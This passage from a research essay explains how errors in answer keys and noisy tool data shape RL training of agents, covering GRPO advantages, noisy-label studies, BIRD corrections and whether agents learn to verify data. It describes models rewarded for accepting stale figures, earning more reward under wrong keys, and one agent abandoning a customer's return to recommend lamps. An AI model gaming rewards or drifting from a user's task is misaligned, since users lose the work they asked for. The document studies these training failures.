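Noise in the data affects training differently from an error in the answer key. Suppose Larkfield Dental owes $900, but a tool returns a stale balance of $1,700. If the key lists $900, training rewards an agent that checks the balance elsewhere. If the key also lists $1,700, training rewards an agent that accepts the stale figure and penalises one that checks.

GRPO can turn a small rubric error into a strong training signal. In the earlier example, suppose whoever wrote the rubric also stopped at ten orders. The 15 attempts that stop after one page then score 1.0, for an advantage of +0.26 each, while the one that fetches every page scores 0.8, for an advantage of −3.87. Training therefore strongly discourages fetching every page.

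Some earlier research suggested that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the mathematics data behind one such result and found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed those and trained a model on wrong answers alone. Its accuracy was 8.5–10% lower than with a correct key, and no better than when they rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

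The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier attempts, so it could reproduce them easily and earned more reward under the wrong answer key than under the correct one. A rising reward during training does not prove that the answer key is right.

Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes in BIRD, a widely used collection of questions paired with SQL queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. They trained each of five models twice, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones, and tested them on questions whose answers other people had corrected. The models trained on the original examples had 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy than those trained on the corrected ones.

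Changing the training method didn't make up for wrong answers in the training data. When half of the mathematics answers were wrong, five alternatives did about as well as basic GRPO, and all scored 3.1–7.3% below GRPO trained on correct answers. One of the five was designed for incorrect rewards and was given the true error rate.

Simulated companies can have the same fault. SynthCorp's first official count of Bronze members was wrong, and every run of Claude Opus 5.5 had given the same wrong number. If a developer had used that answer for training, every attempt might have earned full marks for reading the wrong table.

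Injected noise can also remove the only evidence for an answer, in which case even a correct answer key rewards guessing. Chen and colleagues and Meituan avoid this by keeping tasks solvable, but their agents get no practice at recognising when a question can't be answered from the data. Teaching that would require some unsolvable tasks, with an answer key that accepts responses limited to what the data show.

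### Do agents learn to check their data?

An agent could do well on noisy tests in at least three ways. It might examine its data more carefully, recognise the particular faults it encountered in training, or simply keep going after something goes wrong.

Much of the evidence suggests that training on imperfect data teaches agents to persist. On noisy retail tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 13.7 tool calls after clean training and 11.4 after NoisyAgent's training. An agent that had learned to verify its data would probably make more calls, unless it also made fewer wasted calls.

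In one noisy task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then began recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The model trained with noise completed both returns. Chen and colleagues looked at 23 tasks that only the trained model solved under noise. In 78% of them, the untrained model had already gathered the right information but failed to take the final step, so the gains there came from finishing the task rather than detecting bad data.

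Training on CoreCraft, by contrast, raised GLM 4.6's average number of turns on the Tool Decathlon from 27.9 to 33.2. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model was verifying or refining its work. It could also have continued longer on tasks that it used to abandon.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to separating general skill at handling faults from recognition of faults seen in training. They trained a model on typing errors, rewordings and extra tools, then tested it on misleading descriptions. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after training on clean data. When an equally large training set also included misleading descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3%. Practice with other faults therefore accounted for a little over a third of the improvement, and the rest required practice with misleading descriptions.

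Training also carried over to unfamiliar scenarios in the refetching study, but the models learned to match people's preferences rather than to detect changed data.

If every truncated result in training stops at ten rows, an agent may learn only to ask for more whenever it sees ten rows. A developer could test for this by including searches that stop at 25 rows and checking whether the agent still asks for more. The test should also include complete lists that happen to have ten rows. An agent could reasonably make one extra request to confirm that such a list is complete, but if it still warned of missing rows after that, the warning would be a false alarm.
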